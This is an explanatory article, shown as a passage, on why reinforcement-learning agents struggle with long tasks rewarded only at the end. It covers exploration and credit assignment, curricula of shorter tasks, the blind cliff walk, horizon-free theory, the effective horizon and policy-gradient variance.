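# Learning long tasks from rewards given only at the end, and how curricula of shorter tasks help

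## Background: rewards, horizons and curricula

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward from an environment. The agent may be a program playing a board game, the controller of a simulated robot, or a language model working through a problem in several steps. RL works well when rewards come soon after the actions that earn them. It does much worse on long tasks that give a reward only on completion, because the agent rarely reaches the reward by chance, and when it does, it gets little information about which of its many earlier actions helped. A common remedy is a curriculum, a schedule of the tasks, starting points or goals the agent trains on. Most curricula start with short or easy tasks and work up to the full one, called the target task.

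### A key, a door and a goal

In one example task, a wall with a locked door splits a small board of square tiles into two rooms. The agent starts in one room with a key on the floor, and must pick up the key, unlock the door and walk to a goal tile in the other room. It receives a reward of 1 when it steps onto the goal tile and 0 at all other times.

At each step the environment is in some state, which here consists of the positions of the agent, the key and the goal, the direction the agent faces, and whether the door is open. The agent observes the state, or the part of it within view, and takes an action, such as turning left, moving forward or picking up an object. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In current work, a neural network usually computes the policy. The environment then moves to a new state and returns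 a reward. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, and one such attempt is called an episode.

The agent's objective is a high return, the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

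Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The puzzle has only one reward, so the return from any step is γ raised to the number of steps still to go. With γ = 0.99, a goal 30 steps away is worth 0.74 and a goal 300 steps away is worth 0.05. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains that practitioners accept this distortion, even though it biases the solution, because optimising over very long horizons is hard and discounting shortens the effective horizon.

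The horizon is the number of steps or dependent stages a task takes to complete. A task can take more steps without having more stages. The puzzle has three stages on any board (key, door, goal), but the number of steps grows with the size of the rooms.

Training alternates between collecting episodes and adjusting the policy. Jaeger and Geiger describe two main ways of adjusting it. Value learning trains a network to predict the return of each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. Policy-gradient methods directly raise the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. Both depend on differences in reward. If every episode so far has returned 0, the value network correctly predicts 0 for every action, and the policy gradient is 0, so the policy doesn't change.

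A sparse reward is one the agent rarely receives, here only at the goal. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, say 0.1 for the key and 0.1 for the door. Dense rewards usually make learning easier, but someone has to design them, and a careless design can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent that gets 0.1 for every pickup and can also drop the key may do best by repeatedly dropping it and picking it up. A curriculum can leave the target task's reward unchanged and change only what the agent practises on.

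The puzzle is a real benchmark. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* specifies four board sizes, from 5×5 to 16×16 tiles, and seven actions, two of which have no use in this task. The reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ step limit) instead of the plain 1 in the example, so an agent that finishes halfway through its allowance receives 0.55 and one that finishes on the last step receives 0.1. The reward still comes only at the end. As *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, the agent gets nothing for picking up the key or opening the door. The 8×8 version is harder than it sounds. According to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), the agent sees only a 7×7 square of tiles, mostly in front of it, and the wall, the door, the key and the agent's starting place move between episodes,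 so it cannot memorise one route.

### Finding the reward, and learning from it

Suppose an untrained agent acts at random. To earn any reward, it has to reach the key, face it, pick it up, find the door, face it, unlock it and cross the second room before time runs out. Random behaviour seldom achieves this, and in unfavourable environments the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Until the agent succeeds once, the learning algorithm receives a reward of 0 for every episode, even one in which the agent fetched the key and opened the door. This is the problem of exploration, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known in order to find reward. Jaeger and Geiger give an example from chess. An agent that plays random moves against a grandmaster-level program loses practically every game and gets a reward of −1 each time. If it happens to play a better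 move, the reward doesn't reflect this unless the agent goes on to win.

Suppose an episode reaches the goal by luck after 300 steps. The agent had to pick up the key, but 200 of its steps were unnecessary wandering. A plain policy-gradient method raises the probability of all 300 actions because they all came before the reward. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is the problem of credit assignment. Over many successes, the effect of useless actions averages out, because they are about as common in failed episodes as in successful ones, while every successful episode includes picking up the key. Three or four successes are too few for this averaging to work.

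Long delays make this worse. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that most methods use closeness in time as a stand-in for cause, so the last few steps before the goal get most of the credit and fetching the key, which happened long before, gets little. Fetching the key is also worth nothing if the agent's policy never goes on to open the door, so the early stages of the task are hard to value until the agent has more or less learned the later ones.

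Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish delayed rewards from sparse rewards, which writers often conflate. A delayed reward arrives long after the action that caused it, but it may still vary from episode to episode. For example, a game that gives a score only after the last move has a delayed reward, but the agent can learn from every episode because some scores are higher than others. When rewards are sparse, the agent's actions rarely change the outcome. The key-door-goal puzzle has a reward that is both delayed and sparse.

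Failures of exploration and credit assignment look alike in an experiment, because the agent fails either way. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest separating them by checking whether the agent's experience already contains enough successful episodes. If it does, the remaining failure comes from credit assignment. How many successes are enough is an open question, and they treat the smallest sufficient proportion as a measure of how good a credit-assignment method is. Common algorithms clearly need more than a handful, since they often fail to learn from a few isolated successes and improve when researchers have them replay those successes more often. The test separates the two difficulties only partially, because an agent that assigns credit well reaches the goal more often and so collects better data.

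### Forms of curriculum

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines a curriculum as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each point holds a batch of experience, an arrow means that the agent should train on one batch before the next, and every path ends at the target task. In practice most curricula are a single ordered list of tasks with the target task last. A person or program has to create the tasks, put them in order, and decide when to move on. Usually the agent moves on when its performance on a task stops improving or after a fixed number of episodes, but some methods keep choosing tasks throughout training by measuring the agent's learning progress. What the agent learned on one task must also carry over to the next, typically because training continues from the same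 network weights. This may not happen, and a badly chosen task can leave the agent worse at the target task.

The most familiar form of curriculum uses easier or shorter tasks. An agent could train on the 5×5 version of the puzzle, then on the 6×6, 8×8 and 16×16 boards. *Online Optimization of Curriculum Learning Schedules using Evolutionary Optimization* (2024) gives this adjustable size as its reason for using the benchmark. The agent could also train on subtasks, which are shorter tasks that are components of the target task or steps towards it, such as a room that contains only a key. Narvekar and colleagues use the example of Quick Chess, which teaches children the game on a 5×5 board with only pawns, then adds the king, and later the other pieces and the full board.

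Another form of curriculum keeps the same board but changes where the agent starts. The agent begins one step from the goal, then in the open doorway, then beside the locked door with the key in hand, and finally at its usual start. Reward is therefore close from the first episode, and each new start is only a few steps from a position the agent can already handle. The method needs a simulator, or a person willing to place the agent at the chosen start each time. Minoru Asada and colleagues used it in 1996 to train a robot to shoot a ball into a goal, estimating the robot's distance from the goal's size in its camera image.

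A curriculum can also keep the start fixed and begin with nearer goals. The agent gets its reward first for reaching the key, then the door, then the goal tile. The policy usually takes the current goal as an extra input, so one network can serve all the goals.

Lastly, the schedule can start with a short time limit and lengthen it during training, which reduces the time the agent spends wandering aimlessly. But the agent cannot reach the reward if the limit is shorter than the quickest route, so on a sparse-reward task a short limit makes sense mainly when the start is also moved closer to the goal, or the goal closer to the start.

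### Origins

Marvin Minsky stated the credit-assignment problem in 1961. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but a vast number of decisions come before the result, and a learning program must divide the credit among them. Minsky also argued in the same essay that no learning system will handle very hard problems without a graded sequence of easier ones. Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed the credit-assignment problem, and his *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) described methods that learn from the change between successive predictions, without waiting for the final outcome. Graded sequences of tasks have an older relative in the animal-training method that B. F. Skinner and others called shaping. Narvekar and colleagues date the first curricula for artificial agents to the early 1990s,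 with work on grammar learning and robot control, whereas Jaeger and Geiger cite a 1985 paper by Oliver Selfridge and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularised curriculum learning in 2009, when they showed that ordering training examples from simple to complex can improve both learning speed and generalisation. Their work concerned supervised learning, in which the training data are supplied in advance. In reinforcement learning the agent's own behaviour produces the data, so the order of tasks also affects what data the agent sees.

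### Gridworlds and first-person 3D worlds

Much of the experimental evidence comes from two kinds of simulated environment. One is the gridworld, a flat board of tiles, each empty or occupied by an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. In Minigrid, the library that contains the key-door-goal puzzle, actions have no random effects by default, and the agent receives a small top-down view of nearby tiles, the direction it faces and a written instruction. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai et al., 2023) describes the library as built for simplicity. A researcher can define a new task in a few lines of code, run it quickly and watch the whole board from above, which makes it easy to see where a policy goes wrong. Gridworlds also suit the study of curricula because a program can generate tasks of any size.

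Miniworld, the companion library to Minigrid, provides 3D environments made of connected rooms with objects in them. The agent receives a colour image of 80 by 60 pixels from its own viewpoint. The actions are almost the same as in Minigrid, and the reward is again sparse by default. The agent has to learn to recognise objects as well as plan, since a key across the room is only a few pixels that change with every step. Researchers use such environments to check whether results from grid worlds still hold when perception is harder.

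Skills learned on one task do not always transfer well to another. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent to go to a named object in a gridworld, then used its weights to start training on a 3D version of the same task. Reusing the network that predicts returns improved learning over 200,000 steps by about 4%. Reusing the network that chooses actions made learning about 9% worse on average, though results varied widely.

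### How to read a result

A curriculum can improve sample efficiency, so that the agent needs less experience to reach a given level, or final performance, the level at which results stop improving. Narvekar and colleagues measure the first by time to threshold, the amount of training needed to reach a chosen return on the target task, and the second by comparing agents after their learning has levelled off. Many experiments stop before that point, which makes the two benefits easy to confuse. The problem is especially serious with a sparse reward, because an agent that has never found the reward has a return of exactly zero, and its learning curve looks the same whether it could never succeed or would have succeeded after another million steps.

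Whether a curriculum appears to save training time can depend on whether the steps spent on subtasks are counted. Suppose an agent trains for 3 million steps on subtasks and then needs 2 million steps on the target task, while an agent trained only on the target task needs 4 million. If only steps on the target task count, the curriculum halves the training time. If all steps count, it adds a million. Narvekar and colleagues call these the weak and strong transfer settings. Either can be reasonable, depending on how much time and compute the subtasks take. Most studies leave out the hours a person spent designing the curriculum, treating them as already spent.

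Two baselines help interpret a curriculum's results. Comparing it with an agent trained only on the target task shows whether the other tasks help at all. Comparing it with uniform sampling, which trains on all the tasks equally often and in no order, shows whether the schedule helps. If a curriculum beats target-only training but only ties with uniform sampling, the gain comes from including easier tasks, not from their order. With twenty tasks, uniform sampling gives only a twentieth of the episodes to the target, so a good schedule may win simply by avoiding practice on tasks the agent has mastered or cannot yet begin. Success on the target task is the measure to compare, since average success across the tasks a schedule picks can rise merely because it picks easy ones.

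## Theory: why the first reward is so rarely found

How long an agent takes to find its first reward depends on the chance that random play completes the task, a chance that is easy to calculate in a toy problem.

### The blind cliff walk

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the blind cliff walk, a row of N states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent to the next state, and the wrong one ends the attempt. The agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the last state and 0 otherwise. Learning the correct action in one state doesn't help the agent find it in another.

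An untrained agent picks each action half the time. To succeed it must pick the right one N times in a row, so the chance of success in one attempt is

(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 2⁻ᴺ

and the agent needs 2ᴺ attempts on average. For N = 10 that is 1,024 attempts. For N = 20 it is about a million, and for N = 40 about 1.1 trillion. A simulator running a thousand attempts a second would get through the first in a second, the second in 17 minutes and the third in 35 years. An unlucky agent takes longer still: after 2ᴺ attempts there remains a 37% chance that it has seen no reward at all.

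Training does not bring the first reward any sooner, because the policy does not change until that reward arrives. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, ran a standard policy-gradient learner on cliff walks of different sizes N, with 20 runs for each. The number of steps the learner needed grew exponentially with N when every attempt began at the first state, but only quadratically when they started attempts near the end and moved the start backwards.

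The base matters as much as the exponent. Ten states with four actions each are as hard as twenty states with two. But an agent with a 90% chance of acting correctly in each state would complete a 40-state walk about once in 68 attempts.

It also matters what a mistake costs. Suppose the wrong action merely moved the agent back one state, or did nothing, and the attempt had no time limit. The average number of steps before random play reaches the reward would then be:

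| States (N) | Wrong action ends the attempt | Wrong action moves the agent back one state | Wrong action does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 110 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 420 | 40 |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion | 1,640 | 80 |

All three versions require the same 40 right actions, yet only one of them is hopeless.

### A video game and a robot arm

Real tasks have no single right action at each step, but the same multiplication applies to their stages. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of chambers, and the first reward is a key in the first chamber. Salimans and Chen write the chance of getting it as a product:

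P(key) = P(down the first ladder) × P(down the rope) × P(down the second ladder) × P(jump over the skull) × P(up the third ladder)

Each factor is the chance of completing one stretch of play, given that the agent has completed the stretches before it. If each were one in ten, the product would be one in 100,000. Uniformly random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps, so a training run of 5 million steps, a common size for small experiments, would contain about ten rewards. Whether ten are enough to learn from depends on credit assignment.

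Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, measured how often a uniformly random policy succeeds at three tasks with a simulated Sawyer robot arm: putting a block in a bin, putting a lid on a box and putting a peg in a hole. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent came close enough to the goal at any moment. They saw no successes in 75 million steps, or 600,000 attempts, on each task. They also saw none in 40 million steps on a fourth task, in which a point moves through a spiral maze.

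Random play might still succeed very rarely, since by the usual statistical rule 600,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 200,000. The success rate of random play also doesn't determine how long a better explorer would take, and Liu and colleagues' own method first succeeded after thousands of attempts. But an agent that relied on random actions would have spent all 75 million steps learning nothing about the goal.

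### Is length itself the cause?

These examples suggest that long tasks are hard because they are long. Theorists have tested a precise version of that claim by studying sample complexity, the number of episodes a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose average return is within some small ε of the best possible. To compare long and short tasks fairly, they cap the total reward of an episode at 1. Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that even with this cap, the number of episodes must grow in proportion to the horizon, H.

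Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) refuted the conjecture in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* For a problem with S states and A actions, they gave an algorithm whose number of episodes grows polynomially with S, A and 1/ε, but with at most the cube of the logarithm of the horizon H. Lengthening the horizon from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles the logarithm, which raises their bound about eightfold. A bound proportional to H would rise a hundredfold.

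Wang and colleagues' proof uses two ideas. First, the agent need not consider every policy, because a finite list can contain a nearly optimal policy for any problem of the given size. The list they build is enormous, but the amount of data the search needs depends only on the logarithm of its length. Second, the agent can reuse data. If it once took action a in state s and landed in state s′, that observation can serve as a step in a simulated episode of any other policy that takes a in s. The agent can then evaluate many policies from the same experience, and it returns to the environment only when a policy would visit states for which it has too little data.

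Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the logarithm, so their number of episodes does not depend on H. However, their bound is about (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵, which is exponential in the number of states. With ten states and two actions, even an exponent of just S gives 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, whereas random play needs 1,024 attempts on a cliff walk of that size. The bound is a guarantee for the worst possible problem, and its purpose is to settle how the number of episodes scales with H.

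Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, later replaced the exponential with a polynomial in S and A. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, reduced the number of episodes to roughly SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε. The first term is the number of episodes needed when every episode lasts one step. Apart from the start-up episodes in the second term, a horizon of a million steps therefore requires no more episodes than a horizon of one.

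A good explorer can solve the blind cliff walk without exponentially many attempts. Suppose the agent remembers which actions it has tried in each state and what happened. From each failed attempt it learns that one action in one state ends the attempt without reward, and it never takes that action there again. After at most N failures it knows the right action in every state. On the 40-state walk it succeeds within 41 attempts instead of a trillion, without any reward to guide it.

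### What the guarantee requires

The horizon-free results depend on several conditions, and some are easier to meet than others.

Wang and colleagues require that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1. They chose this condition partly because it allows for sparse rewards, such as a single reward of 1 for completing the task.

The experience needed is counted here in episodes rather than steps. Longer episodes contain more steps, and Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to H, so longer tasks still take more simulator time.

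The environment must follow the same rules at every step, because otherwise an observation from step 5 gives no information about step 500. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the rules can change from step to step, a factor of √H returns that no algorithm can avoid.

Most important, the number of states must be small and must stay fixed as the horizon grows. Raising the time limit on one small board meets these conditions, but the cliff walk does not, because a longer walk has more states. Most tasks that people would call long do not meet them either. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) analysed a collection of standard benchmarks, the largest of which have tens of millions of states. With ten million states, the factor S⁸ alone is 10⁵⁶.

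When the number of states grows with the length of the task, even the best exploration method can get stuck. A keypad lock with a four-digit code gives no response until someone has entered all four digits. There are 10,000 possible codes, so an even chance of opening the lock takes 5,000 tries. A wrong code rules out only itself, whereas a fall off the cliff identifies the mistake. More generally, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm there is some deterministic task with A actions and T steps on which it needs about T × Aᵀ/2 steps in total.

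Common deep RL methods do not explore the way the theorems assume. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, draws its actions at random from the current policy. The deep Q-network (DQN), a value-learning method, usually takes the action with the highest predicted return and occasionally a random one. Neither keeps a record of what it has tried. If an action on the cliff ends an attempt with a reward of 0, the prediction for that action stays at 0, the same as for the right action, so the agent makes the same mistake again.

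Algorithms with guarantees usually add a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. This is straightforward when a table has one row per state, but much harder when a neural network reads camera images, because the agent may never see exactly the same image twice. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the algorithm must also carry each bonus back from later states to earlier ones through the network's predictions, and that proofs exist only for much simpler function classes than neural networks. Methods that explore at random still need a number of samples exponential in the horizon in the worst case.

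### The effective horizon

The worst case doesn't explain why PPO and DQN, which explore at random, still solve many tasks with long horizons. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan looked for the reason in 155 deterministic environments with horizons of 10 to 200 steps: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark of generated games, and 33 Minigrid gridworlds. They used a program to list every state in each environment so that they could calculate exact values instead of estimating them.

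One study measured the average return from taking a given action and then playing at random until the end. In 104 of its 155 environments, the action with the highest average in each state was also the optimal one. An agent in such an environment can find an optimal policy by trying each action, playing randomly afterwards and comparing the averages. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments and only 15 of the other 51.

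Where the property fails, a few steps of planning may repair it. Their algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), builds a solution one action at a time:

1. From the current position, list every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes that follow the sequence and then act at random to the end, and average their returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, move forward one step and repeat.

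In a task with A actions and T steps, GORP needs T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience, where k is the number of steps it searches exhaustively and m is the number of samples it averages for each sequence of k actions. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log m / log A that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It measures how far ahead the agent must look before random play is enough to tell which action is better. The second term converts the averaging into equivalent steps of search. The experience needed therefore grows exponentially with the effective horizon rather than the full one.

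The cliff walk shows how the reward affects the effective horizon. With a single reward at the end of 40 states, the right first action followed by random play earns 2⁻³⁹ on average, or about one success in 550 billion tries, and the wrong one earns nothing. The agent needs hundreds of billions of tries to see the difference, so the effective horizon is about as long as the task. If each right action instead pays 1 point, the right first action followed by random play earns almost 2 points on average and the wrong one earns 0. This gap is practically the same for 40 states as for 4,000, so the effective horizon barely depends on the task's length.

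A third version gives the same points, but all at the end of the attempt. Each attempt has the same total, so the averages and the effective horizon do not change. This reward is delayed but not sparse, so an attempt that fails at state 39 scores higher than one that fails at state 1. Exploration fails on the original cliff because those two attempts score the same, not because the reward comes late.

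Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan calculated an effective horizon of at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. For three actions over 50 steps, the worst-case formula predicts more than 10²⁵ steps of training, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

### How well it predicts deep RL

The researchers trained PPO and DQN for 5 million steps in each of the 155 environments and compared the results with the predictions of several formulas. The rank correlations below cover the environments that each method solved, and show how well a formula orders them by the number of steps needed. The accuracies show how often the formula, with the best possible cut-off, correctly predicted whether the method would solve an environment.

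| Prediction based on | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon and number of actions (worst case) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| States × actions × horizon (strategic exploration) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |
| Always guessing "solved" | – | – | 61% | 75% |

The first row is direct evidence about length, and shows that knowing the horizon and the number of actions helps hardly more than guessing. The effective horizon does far better, and it ranks environments for PPO about as well as DQN's training times do, with a correlation of 0.77. Its lead is smaller in predicting whether DQN would succeed, where two rival formulas reached 85%. Its absolute predictions are typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

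The effective horizon is better at ranking tasks than at predicting how much a given change to a task will help. Across 77 versions of the Minigrid tasks with added rewards for progress, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, a simpler formula based on how many steps ahead the rewards matter reached 0.70.

The follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues added randomness to the 155 environments by giving the game a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action. More than half could still be approximately solved by choosing the actions that looked best under random play. A new version of GORP that uses neural networks solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those in which both failed.

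All of this concerns environments small enough to list state by state, and the calculation ignores how hard it is to recognise a state. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, gave agents the same problems once as a short list of numbers and once as pixels. The form of the input often mattered more than how difficult older measures rate the problem. The effective horizon also leaves out a network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

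Some measures of task difficulty based on random play are unreliable. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested two that run thousands of untrained networks on a task and estimate how strongly a network's random weights determine its score. The tests used robot arms that reach for a target, where the order of difficulty is known. One measure wrongly rated a two-jointed arm as easier to control than a one-jointed arm, and the other wrongly rated a sparse reward as easier than a dense one. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random sampling of weights breaks down when very few weight settings solve the task, as in long tasks with sparse rewards.

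### Few successful paths, and no signal before the end

A long task is hard to explore when only a tiny share of the possible action sequences succeed and every failure gets the same score. Length makes exploration harder when each added step is another chance to fail irreversibly. Extra steps add little difficulty if mistakes are harmless or if a near miss scores higher than an early failure.

*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the effect of a small target from the effect of a late reward in an exactly solvable model. An agent chooses a series of movements and receives nearly all its reward for ending close to a target. When the target is small compared with the agent's distance from it, learning time grows exponentially with the square of that distance. By the paper's formula, an agent whose typical endpoint is six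 target-widths away needs about nine thousand times as long to learn as one whose typical endpoint is four away. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. The number of time steps doesn't affect how long the agent takes to learn to reach the target. The late reward adds only a short phase afterwards, in which the agent straightens its route.

The model makes long tasks easier because only the sum of the movements counts, so an error in one step can cancel an error in another. Each step also has its own parameters, and the agent cannot react to what happens on the way. The result therefore may not apply to a cliff walk, where every step must be right. But it may explain why random play failed completely on the robot arm, which must bring an object to a small region of three-dimensional space.

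Longer tasks are also harder to learn for reasons other than exploration. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) notes that even an agent with perfect predictions of future reward must still learn which action suits each state, and that this mapping can become more complicated as goals get farther away.

The key-door-goal puzzle is closer to the forgiving versions of the cliff walk, because an agent can turn back after a wrong turn and pick up a key it has dropped. Random wandering eventually reaches every tile, but the time it takes grows at least with the square of the room's width, and the time limit covers all three stages. A larger board therefore makes the agent less likely to complete each stage in time. The chance of reaching the reward is the product of the three stages' probabilities, so it falls much faster than any one of them.

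## Theory and diagnostic tests: why a reward at the end teaches so little

An agent that reaches the goal once in every hundred attempts is past the hardest part of exploration, but it may still improve very slowly because it has only one number per episode from which to judge hundreds of actions. Policy-gradient methods apply that number to every action, which makes learning noisy. Methods that learn a value for each state are slow because they pass the reward back through the episode a little at a time.

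### The same weight for every action

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The agent plays N episodes with its current policy and then adjusts the weights of its network in the direction

ĝ = (1/N) Σ Σ (Gₜ − b) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where the first sum runs over the episodes and the second over the steps t of each episode. The last factor, ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ), is the change in the weights that makes action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. Gₜ is the return from step t to the end. The baseline b is usually the average return, so an action becomes more probable only if the episode went better than usual after it, and less probable if it went worse. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the changes that favour each action, weighted by how often the agent takes it, sum to zero. As Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) explain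 in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, it typically reduces the variance, which is how much the update differs from one batch of episodes to the next.

Now let the only reward be R at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. Gₜ equals R at every step, so each episode contributes

(R − b) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

If the agent succeeds in 1% of attempts, the baseline b is 0.01. Every action in a successful episode gets a weight of 0.99, whether or not it helped, and every action in a failed episode gets −0.01, however far the agent got. Discounting changes these weights only according to how late in the episode each action came.

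Useless actions can take several successes to average out. Suppose every episode includes 200 two-way choices that make no difference, and the agent makes each one at random. After four successes, about 25 of those choices will have gone the same way every time, just as picking up the key did. After ten successes, the expected number is 0.4.

### How many successes an update needs

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, work out how much an update can teach in a simple model of a long task. The task has H steps. The agent gets step k right with probability qₖ, provided it got every earlier step right, and it receives a reward of 1 only if all H steps are right. Its chance of success is therefore the product s = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_H. Each step has its own parameter θₖ, which affects qₖ and nothing else. When success is rare, the argument runs roughly as follows:

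1. The signal is the average update to θₖ, which is the rate at which s changes with θₖ. Because s is a product, this rate is s × uₖ, where uₖ is the slope of qₖ divided by qₖ.
2. The noise comes almost entirely from the successes. The baseline is close to 0, so a failed episode contributes next to nothing, while each success contributes uₖ. A fraction s of episodes succeed, so the variance of one episode's contribution is about s × uₖ².
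3. Averaging over N episodes divides the variance by N.
4. The signal-to-noise ratio is the square of the signal divided by the variance of the average:

(s × uₖ)² ÷ (s × uₖ² / N) = N × s

The ratio is simply the number of successes the agent can expect in the batch. A million failures add almost nothing to it.

Motwani and colleagues also show that, at a signal-to-noise ratio of X, the guaranteed improvement from one update is 1/(1 + 1/X) of what it would be without noise. One expected success gives half the noise-free guarantee, nine give 90% and a hundred give 99%. The table shows how many attempts it takes to collect a hundred successes when every step is equally reliable.

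| Steps | Success at 80% per step | Attempts for 100 successes | Success at 95% per step | Attempts for 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 305 | 77% | 129 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 8,700 | 36% | 279 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 7 million | 7.7% | 1,300 |

An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time needs about 800 times as many attempts for a single update on a 50-step task as on a 20-step task. Later updates need fewer attempts as the agent improves, so most of the attempts come at the beginning.

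Rare success also weakens the signal, which is proportional to s. In the analysis by Motwani and colleagues, the gain from even a noise-free update shrinks with s². Larger steps can recover some of that loss, because the success rate curves less where it is close to 0, but a large batch is still needed.

The model assumes that one error ruins the attempt, which is true of the blind cliff walk but not of a room the agent can cross by many routes. It also gives each step its own parameters, whereas the steps in a real network share nearly all of them. Motwani and colleagues find that even for a parameter that every step uses, the batch must still grow exponentially with H. They consider constant reliability too optimistic for language models, which must also keep track of more intermediate results as a chain gets longer. They also prove that training on short chains first keeps the signal strong.

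Every step in the model matters, but most steps in the key-door-goal puzzle do not. For a useless action, the signal is 0 and the noise is about as large as before, so the action's probability drifts at random.

### Passing the reward back one state at a time

Value methods can avoid some of this noise. The agent learns V(s), the return it can expect from state s, and corrects its estimate after each step:

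V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α × [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets, called the temporal-difference error, is the gap between what the agent expected before the step and what it expects after it. Many policy-gradient methods, including PPO, use these errors in place of Gₜ − b. Turning round in a corner barely changes V, so it gets a weight near 0. Picking up the key gets a positive weight because V is higher once the agent has the key. This works only once V is accurate, and the agent has to learn V from the same rare reward.

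An agent that uses one-step updates learns slowly, because each update looks only one state ahead. On the first success, only the value of the state just before the goal changes. On the second, the value of the state before that changes as well. An agent that follows the same 300-step path each time, and updates values in the order it visits the states, needs 300 successes before the value of its starting state changes at all. The first change is also smaller for states farther from the goal. With α = 0.1, the value of a state ten steps away first moves by about one ten-billionth. An agent can learn faster by storing its experience and replaying it, especially if it replays a successful episode backwards from the goal. The method of Schaul and colleagues replays the steps with the largest errors most often.

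Discounting then shrinks the value of a distant reward. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, measure an agent's foresight as 1/(1 − γ) steps, the distance at which a reward keeps about 37% of its value. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, and a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth 0.00004. The agent chooses between actions by the difference in their values, which is smaller still. If a wrong turn at that distance costs two extra steps, the right turn is better by less than a millionth, far below the error of a typical value network. Setting γ to 0.999 extends the agent's foresight to 1,000 steps, but the agent must then cope with the randomness of everything that happens before the reward.

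A multi-step return offers a compromise. The agent adds up the actual rewards of the next n steps and uses its estimate only for what comes after:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 10, the reward travels ten states back per success, so the start of the 300-step path changes after 30 successes instead of 300. Choosing n trades bias against variance. A small n relies on V, which is wrong early in training, so the estimates are biased towards the network's predictions. A large n relies on what happened in the episode, which varies with luck and later mistakes. If the agent makes the correct turn and then a mistake, the return is low even though the turn was correct.

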